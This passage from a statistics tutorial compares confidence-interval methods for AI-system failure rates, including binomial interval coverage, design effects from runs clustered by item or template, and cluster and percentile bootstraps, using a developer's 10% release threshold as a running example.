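Only the normal approximation reaches the 0.95 that the developer requires, so six failures in 100 runs would not justify releasing the system under any of the other four methods, even if every run were independent.

### How coverage oscillates

Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of the normal interval across many rates and sample sizes. One of their examples uses the same interval as the developer's. With 100 runs and a nominal level of 95%, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage drops because the interval for six failures ends at 10.65%, so it includes 10.6% but not 10.7%.

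More runs don't reliably improve coverage. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 runs but only 91.9% with 40. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592. With 591 runs, the interval for a single failure just reaches 0.5%. With 592, it stops slightly short, so it misses the true rate whenever there is exactly one failure, which has a probability of about 15%. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 runs, then falls to 85.2% at 954.

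Textbooks often allow the normal interval if the expected numbers of failures and successes are both at least five. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under this rule, however many runs there are. Raising the minimum to ten only raises the lowest coverage to 92.6%. Evaluators can't check the rule because they don't know the true rate. The problem is worst for rare failures. Agresti reports that at a 1% failure rate, it takes 7,963 runs before the normal interval's coverage stays at or above 94%.

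The following table shows the coverage of 95% two-sided intervals for rates and sample sizes that are common in safety work, assuming independent runs.

| Runs | True rate | Normal | Wilson | Mid-p | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 2% | 33.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 63.9% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 91.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
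| 50 | 2% | 63.5% | 92.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 50 | 5% | 92.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 2% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 98.3% |

Most of the normal interval's misses occur when no run fails, because the interval then has zero width. With 20 runs and a true failure rate of 1%, no run fails 82% of the time.

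Clopper-Pearson coverage is above 97.5% in every row. Agresti and Min explain why this happens at low rates. The interval for zero failures extends above the true rate, so no interval can miss by being too low. Only the lower limit can be wrong, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. With 100 runs, this applies to all rates up to 3.6%.

Two-sided coverage also doesn't show whether the intervals miss above or below the true rate. Wilson's coverage in the fourth row is only 91.1%, but every miss is an interval that lies entirely above the true rate and so overstates the danger. The normal interval's misses in the same row almost all understate it. One-sided coverage is therefore more relevant to a developer who needs an upper bound. Garthwaite and colleagues average the coverage of 95% upper bounds with 50 runs over all rates above the zero-failure bound, and find 96.6% for Clopper-Pearson,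 95.2% for mid-p, 94.9% for Wilson, 94.8% for Jeffreys and 92.8% for the normal formula.

### Guaranteed coverage or coverage close to nominal

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% method should cover the truth at least 95% of the time at every rate, or about 95% of the time on average. Brown and colleagues favour the average and call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, a simpler variant of Wilson's that adds about two failures and two successes and then applies the normal formula. They argue that coverage is approximate whatever the method, because most statistical models are approximations, and that readers already understand a stated level as approximate.

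Several statisticians who commented on their article disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta asked who would prefer a fortune teller who is right less often than claimed to one who is right more often. They also questioned how much longer the guarantee makes intervals, since other exact intervals are shorter than Clopper-Pearson. With 25 runs, two such intervals were on average shorter than Wilson's when the true rate was below 10%. Brown and colleagues replied that at other rates these intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than the ones they recommend.

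Agresti and Min recommend these shorter intervals when a legal or regulatory setting requires a guarantee. The Clopper-Pearson method tests each candidate rate twice, once in each direction, and allows a 2.5% error each time. A single two-sided test can divide the 5% unevenly between the two directions, which shortens the expected interval by 6.5% on average with ten runs. The two-sided test doesn't help with an upper bound, because the upper limit of its interval need not be a valid 97.5% bound on its own. Some of the shorter intervals are also unsuitable for a confidence curve. Thulin notes that for one well-known version, the 90% interval can extend outside the 95% interval.

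Thulin found that the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage guarantee makes it longer than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. An upper bound increases by about 1/(2n). With 100 runs that is half a percentage point, close to the gap between 10.9% and 11.5% in the running example. For an expected interval length of five percentage points, evaluators need about 40 more runs with Clopper-Pearson than with Jeffreys, or 329 runs in total if the true rate is 5%.

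Approximate 95% intervals can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Thulin finds that with 250 runs, the lowest coverage for rates between 1% and 99% is about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for Wilson's. At 2,000 runs, the minimum is still no higher than 94% for either interval. Thulin also finds that an approximate interval widened until its coverage never falls below 95% generally performs worse than Clopper-Pearson.

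Garthwaite and colleagues propose a criterion between the two positions. They call a method locally correct if its average one-sided coverage between each pair of neighbouring drops is at least the nominal level. Good coverage at a rate of 50% then can't compensate for poor coverage at 5%. Clopper-Pearson meets this criterion, and so does mid-p, according to their calculations for up to 200 runs and all the usual confidence levels. The Wilson, Jeffreys and normal intervals don't. Garthwaite and colleagues also construct a method whose average coverage is exactly 95% between each pair of drops, and its intervals are slightly shorter than those of mid-p.

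A local average can still differ from the coverage at the developer's threshold, which is a single rate. With 100 runs, the coverage of the mid-p upper bound rises from 93.0% to 96.9% as the true rate goes from 9.7% to 11.0%, and it is 94.2% at exactly 10%. The next table applies the developer's rule, which allows release if the 95% upper bound is below 10%.

| Upper bound | Most failures that allow release | Release probability at a true rate of 10% | Release probability at a true rate of 5% |
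|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 6 | 11.7% | 76.6% |
| Wilson, mid-p or Jeffreys | 5 | 5.8% | 61.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4 | 2.4% | 43.6% |

Guaranteed coverage is the better standard for an upper bound on harm. The developer has promised that a system with a failure rate of 10% or more will pass at most 5% of the time, and only Clopper-Pearson guarantees that here. It is also so conservative that a system with half the permitted failure rate would pass less than half the time. The developer can make such a system more likely to pass by doing more runs, but people who use an unsafe system can't do anything about a bound that was too low. Mid-p is a sensible choice for plotting the whole confidence curve or comparing systems, where errors in either direction matter about equally.

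Brown and colleagues are right that a guarantee depends on its model. Switching from Wilson to Clopper-Pearson raises the developer's upper bound by 0.3 points, far less than the 2.9 points added by accounting for the choice of items in the earlier normal calculations. Pooled runs are correlated when the target is the population rate, so an exact binomial bound does not guarantee coverage of that rate.

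## How correlated outcomes shrink the effective sample

An exact binomial bound assumes that the developer's 100 runs are independent. But runs on the same item tend to pass or fail together, so the 100 runs give far less information about the population rate than 100 independent runs would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They usually calculate how many independent observations would give the same precision, and use that number in place of the actual count.

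### From a correlation to a design effect

Suppose an evaluation has K clusters of m runs each, so n = Km runs in total, and every run fails with probability p. Runs from different clusters are independent. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two runs from the same cluster. The variance of the observed rate p̂ follows in three steps, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses for repeated attempts at a single problem:

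1. Each run has variance p(1 − p), and any two runs in the same cluster have covariance ρp(1 − p).
2. A cluster has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of its failure count is mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. The K counts are independent, so their variances add up. Dividing by n² gives Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance that n independent runs would give. The second is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0, so the effective sample size is n, and it rises to m when ρ = 1, where each cluster counts as a single observation.

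However many runs the evaluators add to each cluster, the effective sample size can't exceed K/ρ.

### Estimating ρ from 20 items

Analysis of variance estimates ρ by comparing two mean squares. The between-item mean square is m times the sample variance of the item failure shares, or 5 × 0.0341 = 0.1705 in the running example. The within-item mean square is the 0.03 that earlier served as the estimate of W. If all the runs were independent, both would estimate p(1 − p) and should be about equal. Here the first is almost six times the second, and

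ρ = (0.1705 − 0.03) / (0.1705 + 4 × 0.03) = 0.48.

The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.48, or 2.9, and the effective sample size is 34. One can also calculate the design effect without ρ, by dividing the estimated variance of the population rate, 0.001705, by the binomial variance, 0.000564. This gives 3.0 and an effective sample size of 33. The results differ because the two methods estimate the variance of a single run slightly differently. The calculations below use 33. Unlimited runs on these 20 items would give only about as much precision as 41 independent runs.

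This estimate of ρ depends heavily on the item that failed four times. Without that item, the estimate would drop from 0.48 to −0.01, and the design effect would be about 1. Estimates fall below zero when the within-item mean square is larger than the between-item mean square, and analysts usually replace them with zero. If an evaluation has no failures, ρ can't be estimated, because both mean squares are zero.

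### Correlations on other benchmarks

Other evaluations show a wide range of correlations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, collected about 20 answers per prompt. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions generated from each rule. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each response ten times.

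| Evaluation | Cluster | Outcomes per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Item | 5 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 33 of 100 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 of 2,400 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Judged response | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.3 | 1.1 to 1.8 of 10 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | About 45 | 0.87 to 0.91 | About 40 | 127 to 133 |

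For the most correlated model in the third study, doubling the same grader's judgments from ten to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

Lowering the sampling temperature can push ρ towards 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an example in which a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so ρ is one third. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so repeated runs are identical and ρ is 1. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, comes close to this case. It has 30 runs per scenario at temperature zero, and treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times (roughly √30) too small.

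Safety prompts often come in families too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark builders generate many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. It also discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 held-out prompts. In one of the four, the problem appeared in only about half of sampled responses. The card doesn't give the number of failed responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response or the correlation.

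### Clustered standard errors

Most current work on clustering in language-model evaluations goes back to Miller, who took a formula from the social sciences that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Let s be the score of one run and s̄ the average over all n runs. The clustered standard error is

√[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where SE is the usual standard error for independent scores and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs from the same cluster. If two runs in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the runs are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. The formula also works for clusters of different sizes, for which 1 + (m − 1)ρ with an average m is only approximate.

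In the running example, SE² is 0.00057 and the pairs add 0.00106, which gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. The item with four failures accounts for 96% of the added amount. The earlier standard error of 4.1 points, calculated from the 20 item shares, is slightly larger because its variance formula divides by 19 instead of 20. This difference grows as the number of clusters falls.

Miller also reports clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, so the correlation between versions of the same question was about 0.28.

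An interval built from only a standard error again relies on the normal approximation, which works poorly at low failure rates. Also, 20 clusters is a small number for estimating a variance.

### Adapting the Wilson and exact distributions

Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed a simple way to keep the better binomial methods. They needed intervals for rare outcomes in health surveys, including the prevalence of HIV, where neither the binomial formula nor the normal approximation was suitable. In limited simulations, their modified binomial intervals had better coverage than the normal, logit and Poisson alternatives. Their method takes three steps:

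1. Estimate the effective sample size, here p̂(1 − p̂)/Var(p̂) = 0.0564/0.001705 = 33.1.
2. Reduce it to allow for the small number of clusters. The multiplier is (t₉₉/t₁₉)², the squared ratio of quantiles of Student's t distribution with n − 1 = 99 and K − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom. If the evaluators divide the clusters into strata, they subtract the number of strata from K instead of 1.
3. Put the reduced number, n*, in place of n, and p̂n* in place of the failure count, without rounding either.

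The t distribution has wider tails than the normal to allow for an estimated variance, and its tails widen as the degrees of freedom fall. Natalie Dean and Marcello Pagano's 2015 variant replaces the numerator with a normal quantile, which makes n* slightly smaller. For a 95% upper bound in the running example, the multiplier is 0.92 in the 1998 version and 0.90 in the 2015 version, which leaves 30.5 and 29.9 runs. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, SAS's manual for a widely used survey program, describes both versions and lists the 1998 one as the default.

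For the Wilson method, the 2015 variant simplifies to a single formula for the whole confidence distribution:

C(p) = T₁₉((p − p̂) / √(p(1 − p)/33.1)),

where T₁₉ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with 19 degrees of freedom. Apart from that function and the effective sample size, this is Wilson's distribution from the previous section. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* makes the same substitution for n. For the exact method, the upper bounds come from Beta(p̂n* + 1, n* − p̂n*), and n* changes with the level because the ratio of the quantiles does.

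| Method | Runs used | 95% upper bound | Confidence that the rate is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 100 | 11.2% | 0.909 |
| Wilson | 33.1 | 16.7% | 0.778 |
| Wilson with few-cluster adjustment | 29.9 | 17.4% | 0.774 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 100 | 11.5% | 0.883 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 33.1 | 17.8% | 0.66 |
| Clopper-Pearson with few-cluster adjustment | 29.9 | 18.7% | 0.65 |

(The adjusted rows use the 2015 variant. The runs used apply to the 95% bound. The 1998 version lowers the two adjusted bounds by 0.1 to 0.2 points.)

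The evaluation is now equivalent to about two failures in 33 runs, which leaves the developer far short of 0.95 confidence. These upper bounds are well above the 12.8% from the normal calculation for the population rate, because that calculation used the variance at the observed rate of 6%. The Wilson and exact methods account for the larger variance at higher candidate rates. At 17%, for example, p(1 − p) is two and a half times as large as at 6%.

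The adjusted bounds assume that the design effect would still be 3 if the true rate were 17%, and nothing in the data supports or contradicts that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a "first-order heuristic" and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate. The adjusted Clopper-Pearson bound is no longer exact, because its guarantee depended on a true binomial count.

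The larger weakness is that evaluators have to estimate the design effect from the same few clusters. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, simulated 648 survey designs. Every method except the normal interval had good coverage when they used the true effective sample size, but coverage was too low for all methods when they estimated it from clustered data. Estimating one common ρ and applying the design-effect formula worked better than estimating the variance directly. In designs with ρ = 0.25 and about 200 observations, it reduced the typical error in the effective sample size by between 6% and 56%. The gains were smallest when all strata had the same rate and sampling fraction. This is closest to the developer's case, where the two approaches gave effective sample sizes of 34 and 33. The simulations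 also excluded correlations above 0.25 and samples with an estimated variance of zero, so they don't cover an evaluation with no failures. The next section simulates the coverage of the adjusted Wilson bound for data like the developer's.

The design effect can also be below 1. In the running example, the estimated fixed-set rate has a variance of 0.0003, which gives a design effect of 0.53 and an effective sample size of 188. By default, SAS reduces any adjusted effective sample size above n to n, as Korn and Graubard recommended. It would therefore return the ordinary binomial bound for 100 runs, which is wider than necessary for the fixed-set rate.

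### One hundred problems from ten templates

The statistician Guang Qiu tested the design effect on real model results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu used a small mathematics model to generate 64 answers to each problem in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems made by varying the names and numbers in templates. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with 16 answers each, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same and changing only the number of templates.

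| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, independent-sample interval | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The nominal 95% intervals in the third column stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. With ten templates, the intervals missed the true value about half the time. The bootstrap in the last column resamples whole templates, so it accounts for the clustering, but ten templates are too few for its coverage to reach the nominal level.

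Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 in pilot data from 15 other questions. With that value, the textbook formula predicts that the standard deviation with ten templates is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, times the standard deviation with 100 templates. The measured ratio was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template sets each used a large share of those available, so they varied less from one another. Correcting for the finite supply raises the prediction to 3.49.

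SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, has much weaker clustering. Qiu used the published results of 129 submitted systems, and the median share of variance between repositories was only 0.034. But even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The two-repository sample was about as precise as 26 random tasks. When the 40 tasks were spread over eight repositories, the standard deviation was 4% lower than with random selection.

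The cluster bootstrap failed badly with few repositories. Its coverage fell from 0.91 with eight repositories to 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. Resampling a single repository returns the same tasks every time, so the interval has zero width. Intervals that assume independent samples still had coverage of 0.83 with one repository.

When an evaluation set has too few clusters to estimate how much they differ, evaluators need an estimate from other data. Qiu estimated ρ from the pilot data, or from ten earlier submissions on SWE-bench, and widened the independent-sample interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For the average score of a single attempt, this raised coverage on the concentrated sets to between 0.93 and 0.98 for GSM-Symbolic and to 0.94 or 0.95 for SWE-bench, even with only one repository. Three earlier submissions predicted the spread nearly as well as ten.

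The correction failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was 0.85 and 0.76, as mentioned earlier. Pilot estimates of ρ for this quantity ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions the pilot included. Qiu suspects that the pilot was too small, because using 24 questions instead of 15 raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82, but can't rule out faults in the formula. The failure matters for safety because a developer may want to know how often an attacker with 16 tries would succeed at least once.

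A developer with an established test set could borrow ρ in the same way from evaluations of earlier systems, but those systems must be comparable to the new one. On SWE-bench, 90% of submissions had a ρ between 0.007 and 0.073, and Qiu warns that the results don't show that one model's ρ can be used to plan another's evaluation. A newer system that fails only on a few unusual items could have a much higher ρ than its predecessor, which would make an interval based on the borrowed value too narrow.

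### Nested, crossed and unlabelled clusters

The running example treats the 20 items as independent. Suppose instead that they came from five templates with four items each, and that the three items with failures all share one template. Clustering by template gives a standard error of 6.0 points instead of 4.1. With only four degrees of freedom left, the adjusted Wilson upper bound rises from 17.4% to 31%. If the three items belong to different templates, the standard error is 3.7 points, but it still rests on only five clusters. Evaluators who want to generalise to new templates should cluster by template, because the clustered formula then includes every pair of runs from the same template, even runs on different items.

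Nesting can also put versions of the same question in both the pilot and the test data. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates derive from 100 original questions. Qiu first separated pilot and test templates within each difficulty level, and found that 28 to 37 of the pilot's roughly 35 questions also appeared in the test data at another level. Splitting by original question left the single-attempt results almost unchanged but lowered coverage for 16 attempts by two to four percentage points. Safety teams that paraphrase a small set of seed prompts should therefore keep all versions of a seed together, in either the pilot or the test set.

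Clusters are crossed with systems when every system attempts every item. The choice of items then adds much less uncertainty to the difference between two systems than to either system's average rate, because a hard item is hard for both. Suppose a patched version of the developer's system fails three times instead of four on the worst item and does the same as before on the others. Combining the two clustered standard errors as if the item sets were separate gives a standard error of 5.2 points for the difference. Taking the difference on each item first, as Miller recommends, gives 1.0. *Who Gets Named* avoids treating shared prompts as separate by comparing models within each prompt and using the design effect only for comparisons between prompts. *DiagnosticIQ* compared models rule by rule and found no significant difference between any of the four closest pairs of top models. This is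 better evidence that three leading models are indistinguishable than its wide corrected intervals, which don't show it by themselves because all three models answered questions from the same rules.

Differences between systems can be clustered as well. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median correlation of the differences within a subject was 0.001, but one pair had a correlation of 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, this gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to separate that pair reliably from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

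The number of pairs that the test was too small to separate depended on how Kotawala defined the clusters. It was four of nine without clustering, six with clustering by subject, five when each subject was split in half, and all nine when questions were grouped by difficulty. Randomly formed groups gave four again, as expected.

A high correlation within a grouping doesn't show that the grouping belongs in the standard error. Qiu demonstrates this on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark with no record of where its problems came from. Treating the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty as clusters gave ρ = 0.40. When each draw took whole combinations, the formula predicted the increase in the standard deviation fairly well (3.14 against a measured 2.87), and the correction raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. But the extra variance came from changes in the mix of subjects and levels. When Qiu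 kept that mix fixed, ordinary independent-sample intervals had 0.99 coverage. The formula fits whenever a grouping explains variance, so a good fit doesn't prove clustering.

An evaluator should therefore ask which groups would change if someone built the test again. If a new version would keep the same proportions of cyber, biology and fraud prompts, those categories are strata, and differences between them add no sampling error. If it would use new templates or seed prompts, the items that share a template or seed prompt form a cluster. An evaluator can't reliably identify the clusters from the pass and fail results alone, so the item writers have to record each item's source.

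## Bootstrap confidence distributions, from single runs to whole clusters

The adjusted binomial bounds rely on a variance formula and an assumed shape for the distribution. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces both with resampling. Evaluators draw many artificial data sets from their results, recalculate the failure rate in each one, and use the spread of those rates to measure uncertainty. They can resample single runs, which treats all 100 runs as independent, or whole items, which keeps correlated runs together.

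### From resamples to a confidence distribution

For single runs, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 runs at random from the 100 observed runs, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the failure rate p̂* of this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
4. For each rate x, let C(x) be the share of resamples with p̂* ≤ x.

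This is the percentile version, whose 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of the resampled rates. Singh and colleagues show that it is an asymptotic confidence distribution if the limiting distribution of the estimate is symmetric. "Asymptotic" means that the distribution of C at the true rate approaches uniform as the sample grows, so the result doesn't guarantee accurate coverage with 100 runs.

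To see where the symmetry condition comes from, consider what the evaluators want to know, which is how far p̂ tends to fall from the true rate. They can't observe that, so they use the distance between p̂* and p̂ in its place. Applied directly, this substitution gives the basic version:

C(x) = P*(p̂* ≥ 2p̂ − x),

where P* is the share of resamples. It is the percentile version reflected around p̂, so the two agree only if the resampled rates are symmetric. With six failures in 100 runs, the rates are slightly skewed. The 95% interval is 2% to 11% for the percentile version and 1% to 10% for the basic version. The mid-p interval, 2.5% to 12.1%, also extends further above the estimate than below it, so the percentile version has the better shape.

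### Corrections for skewness

The studentised version, or bootstrap-t, divides each error by its own standard error. For every resample, the evaluators calculate

t* = (p̂* − p̂) / SE*,

where SE* is the standard error within that resample. The confidence distribution is

C(x) = 1 − P*(t* ≤ (p̂ − x) / SE).

The 95% upper bound is p̂ minus SE times the 5th percentile of t*. Resampling usually approximates the distribution of t better than that of the raw error, because t's distribution depends less on unknown quantities.

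The BCa version (bias-corrected and accelerated) keeps the percentiles but changes the levels at which the evaluators read them. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, give the bound at level α as

Ĝ⁻¹(Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z_α) / (1 − a(z₀ + z_α)))),

where Ĝ is the percentile distribution and z_α is a normal quantile. The bias correction, z₀ = Φ⁻¹(Ĝ(p̂)), is zero if half the resampled rates lie below the estimate. The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true rate. For an average of n values, it is their skewness divided by 6√n. Solving for the level gives the confidence distribution:

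C(x) = Φ(w / (1 + aw) − z₀), with w = Φ⁻¹(Ĝ(x)) − z₀.

For smooth statistics, such as the mean of a continuous measurement, the coverage error of a one-sided bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with the percentile and basic methods, and to 1/n with the studentised and BCa methods. Quadrupling the sample size halves the first error and quarters the second. *On approximate robust confidence distributions* (2022) gives faster orders, 1/n and 1/n^1.5, but these describe how far the endpoints are from their ideal positions.

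A failure count takes only whole-number values, so coverage jumps by the probability of a single count whenever the true rate passes a bound (see the section on exact methods). That probability shrinks only like 1/√n, so no skewness correction can make the coverage error of a one-sided bound from a count shrink at the faster rate for every true failure rate.

### What the bootstrap does with rare failures

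If the runs are independent, each draw in a resample is a failure with probability p̂. The number of failures in the resample therefore follows a binomial distribution with n trials and rate p̂, so evaluators can calculate the percentile version without simulation. The bootstrap has the same flaw as the normal approximation, because evaluators who use it are judging whether the true rate could be 10% from the spread at 6%.

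The flaw makes the interval useless when no runs fail. Suppose a system fails in 2% of runs and evaluators make 50 runs. The chance of no failures is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Every resample then has a failure rate of zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Because the interval excludes the true rate in those 36% of evaluations, its coverage can't exceed 64%, however many resamples the evaluators draw. The 95% percentile interval has an actual coverage of 63.5%, because the interval almost always contains 2% when at least one run fails.

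In the zero-failure variant of the running example, resampling whole items gives the same result, because all 20 items have a failure share of zero. The studentised version then has a standard error of zero, so t* is undefined. BCa is also undefined, as *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) notes for any sample of identical values. The software in that study uses the percentile version when BCa fails, which would give the developer an upper bound of exactly 0%.

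Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, compared 55 interval methods, including several bootstraps. They measured separately how often each interval fell entirely below and entirely above the true rate, and averaged these error rates over slightly varying true rates to smooth out jumps. The percentile bootstrap was only slightly less biased than the normal interval, and the basic bootstrap was worse. The studentised bootstrap couldn't be computed with four or fewer failures, so they used Clopper-Pearson in those cases. BCa was also highly biased until they modified it for discrete data, after which it was conservative. No bootstrap controlled its errors as well as the mid-p interval.

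A published study of patients with blood clots in the lungs reported complications in one of 225 low-risk patients, with a 95% interval of 0% to 1.3%. Gillibert and colleagues infer that the study used the percentile bootstrap. The mid-p interval for the same data is 0.02% to 2.2%. They estimate that if the true rate were near 2.2%, the upper end of the percentile interval would fall below the true rate about 7.4% of the time, instead of the nominal 2.5%, even if the study had switched to Clopper-Pearson whenever no patient had complications.

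### Adding one artificial failure and one success

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. If 50 runs produce no failures, each resample then contains 52 draws, each with a 1 in 52 chance of failure. The upper end of the 95% interval rises from 0% to 5.8%.

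Anglin tested the repair on simulated text classification, where a mislabeled text corresponds to a failed run. The independent samples had 10 to 250 texts, and true accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. At 95% accuracy, the ordinary percentile interval had coverage of 0.66 with 20 texts and 0.381 with 10, and the normal interval had 0.66 and 0.401. With the artificial observations, coverage was consistently at or above 0.95, and the intervals were no wider than BCa's. Adding two of each overcorrected when accuracy was high and samples were small.

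The repair is more useful for measures without a binomial formula, such as F1, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. With 30 to 100 texts, 10% of them positive, the percentile bootstrap for F1 rarely reached even 0.90 coverage. After Anglin added one observation to each of the four combinations of true and predicted label, coverage was almost always near 0.95. For a simple failure rate with independent runs, Anglin prefers the Agresti-Coull interval because it performs as well and needs no simulation.

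### Resampling whole items

The cluster bootstrap accounts for correlation within items by never splitting them up:

1. Draw 20 items at random from the 20 observed items, with replacement.
2. Keep all five runs of each drawn item. If an item is drawn twice, its runs count twice.
3. Calculate the failure rate over the resulting 100 runs, and repeat.

In the hierarchical bootstrap, the evaluator draws an item and then also draws five runs with replacement from that item's five observed runs. An item with four observed failures might therefore contribute three or five failures.

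In the running example, only three items have failures, so the resampled rate depends mainly on how often the item with four failures is drawn. That item is missing from (19/20)²⁰, or 36%, of resamples, and the failure rate in those resamples averages only 2.1%. It appears once in 38% of resamples, twice in 19%, and at least three times in 8%. The distribution is therefore uneven. With this few items, one can calculate it exactly.

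| Method | 95% upper bound | Confidence that the rate is below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile, resampling runs | 10% | 0.94 |
| Basic, resampling items | 11% | 0.82 |
| Percentile, resampling items | 14% | 0.84 |
| BCa, resampling items | 18% | 0.73 |
| Studentised, resampling items | 26.6% | 0.66 |

(For the percentile and basic versions, the confidence includes half of the resamples that fall exactly on the boundary, like the mid-p correction. BCa starts from this corrected percentile value.)

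The exact 95% upper bound is 14%, because resampled rates of 13% or less make up only 94.99% of the percentile distribution. A simulation with a few thousand resamples will often return 13% instead. The two-sided 95% percentile interval runs from 0% to 15%. It reaches zero because 3.9% of resamples contain none of the three items with failures, but a failure rate of zero is impossible for a system that has already failed six times.

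BCa also depends on how ties are counted. In 11% of resamples, the rate is exactly the observed 6%, and the bias correction changes with how many of these count as "below" the estimate. Counting none gives an upper bound of 16%, and counting all gives 21%. The 18% in the table comes from counting half, as the statistics program MedCalc does.

### One bootstrap too narrow, the other often too wide

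The cluster bootstrap underestimates uncertainty when there are few clusters, for three reasons. First, the resamples vary around the observed average instead of the true one, which makes the standard error too small. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the factor as √((n − 1)/n) for n independent observations. In a cluster bootstrap, n is the number of clusters, so with 20 clusters the factor is 0.975.

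Second, unlike intervals based on Student's t, percentile intervals don't widen to allow for an estimated variance. Even if the cluster averages were normally distributed, these two effects together would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 93% with 20 clusters, 90% with ten and 85% with five.

The third reason matters most for rare failures. Resampling can't produce an item that the evaluators never drew. If their 20 items include none of the worst ones in the population, every resample will also lack them. In the extreme case, Qiu's bootstrap over a single repository had zero coverage.

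The hierarchical bootstrap has the opposite problem and overstates the variance. An item's observed failure share already includes the noise from having only five runs, and resampling the runs adds that noise again. In the earlier notation, with between-item variance B and within-item variance W, the estimate's variance should be B/K + W/(Km), and the hierarchical bootstrap adds roughly (1 − 1/m) × W/(Km) to this. In the running example, the standard error is 4.0 points from the cluster bootstrap, 4.3 from the hierarchical bootstrap, and 4.1 from the direct estimate.

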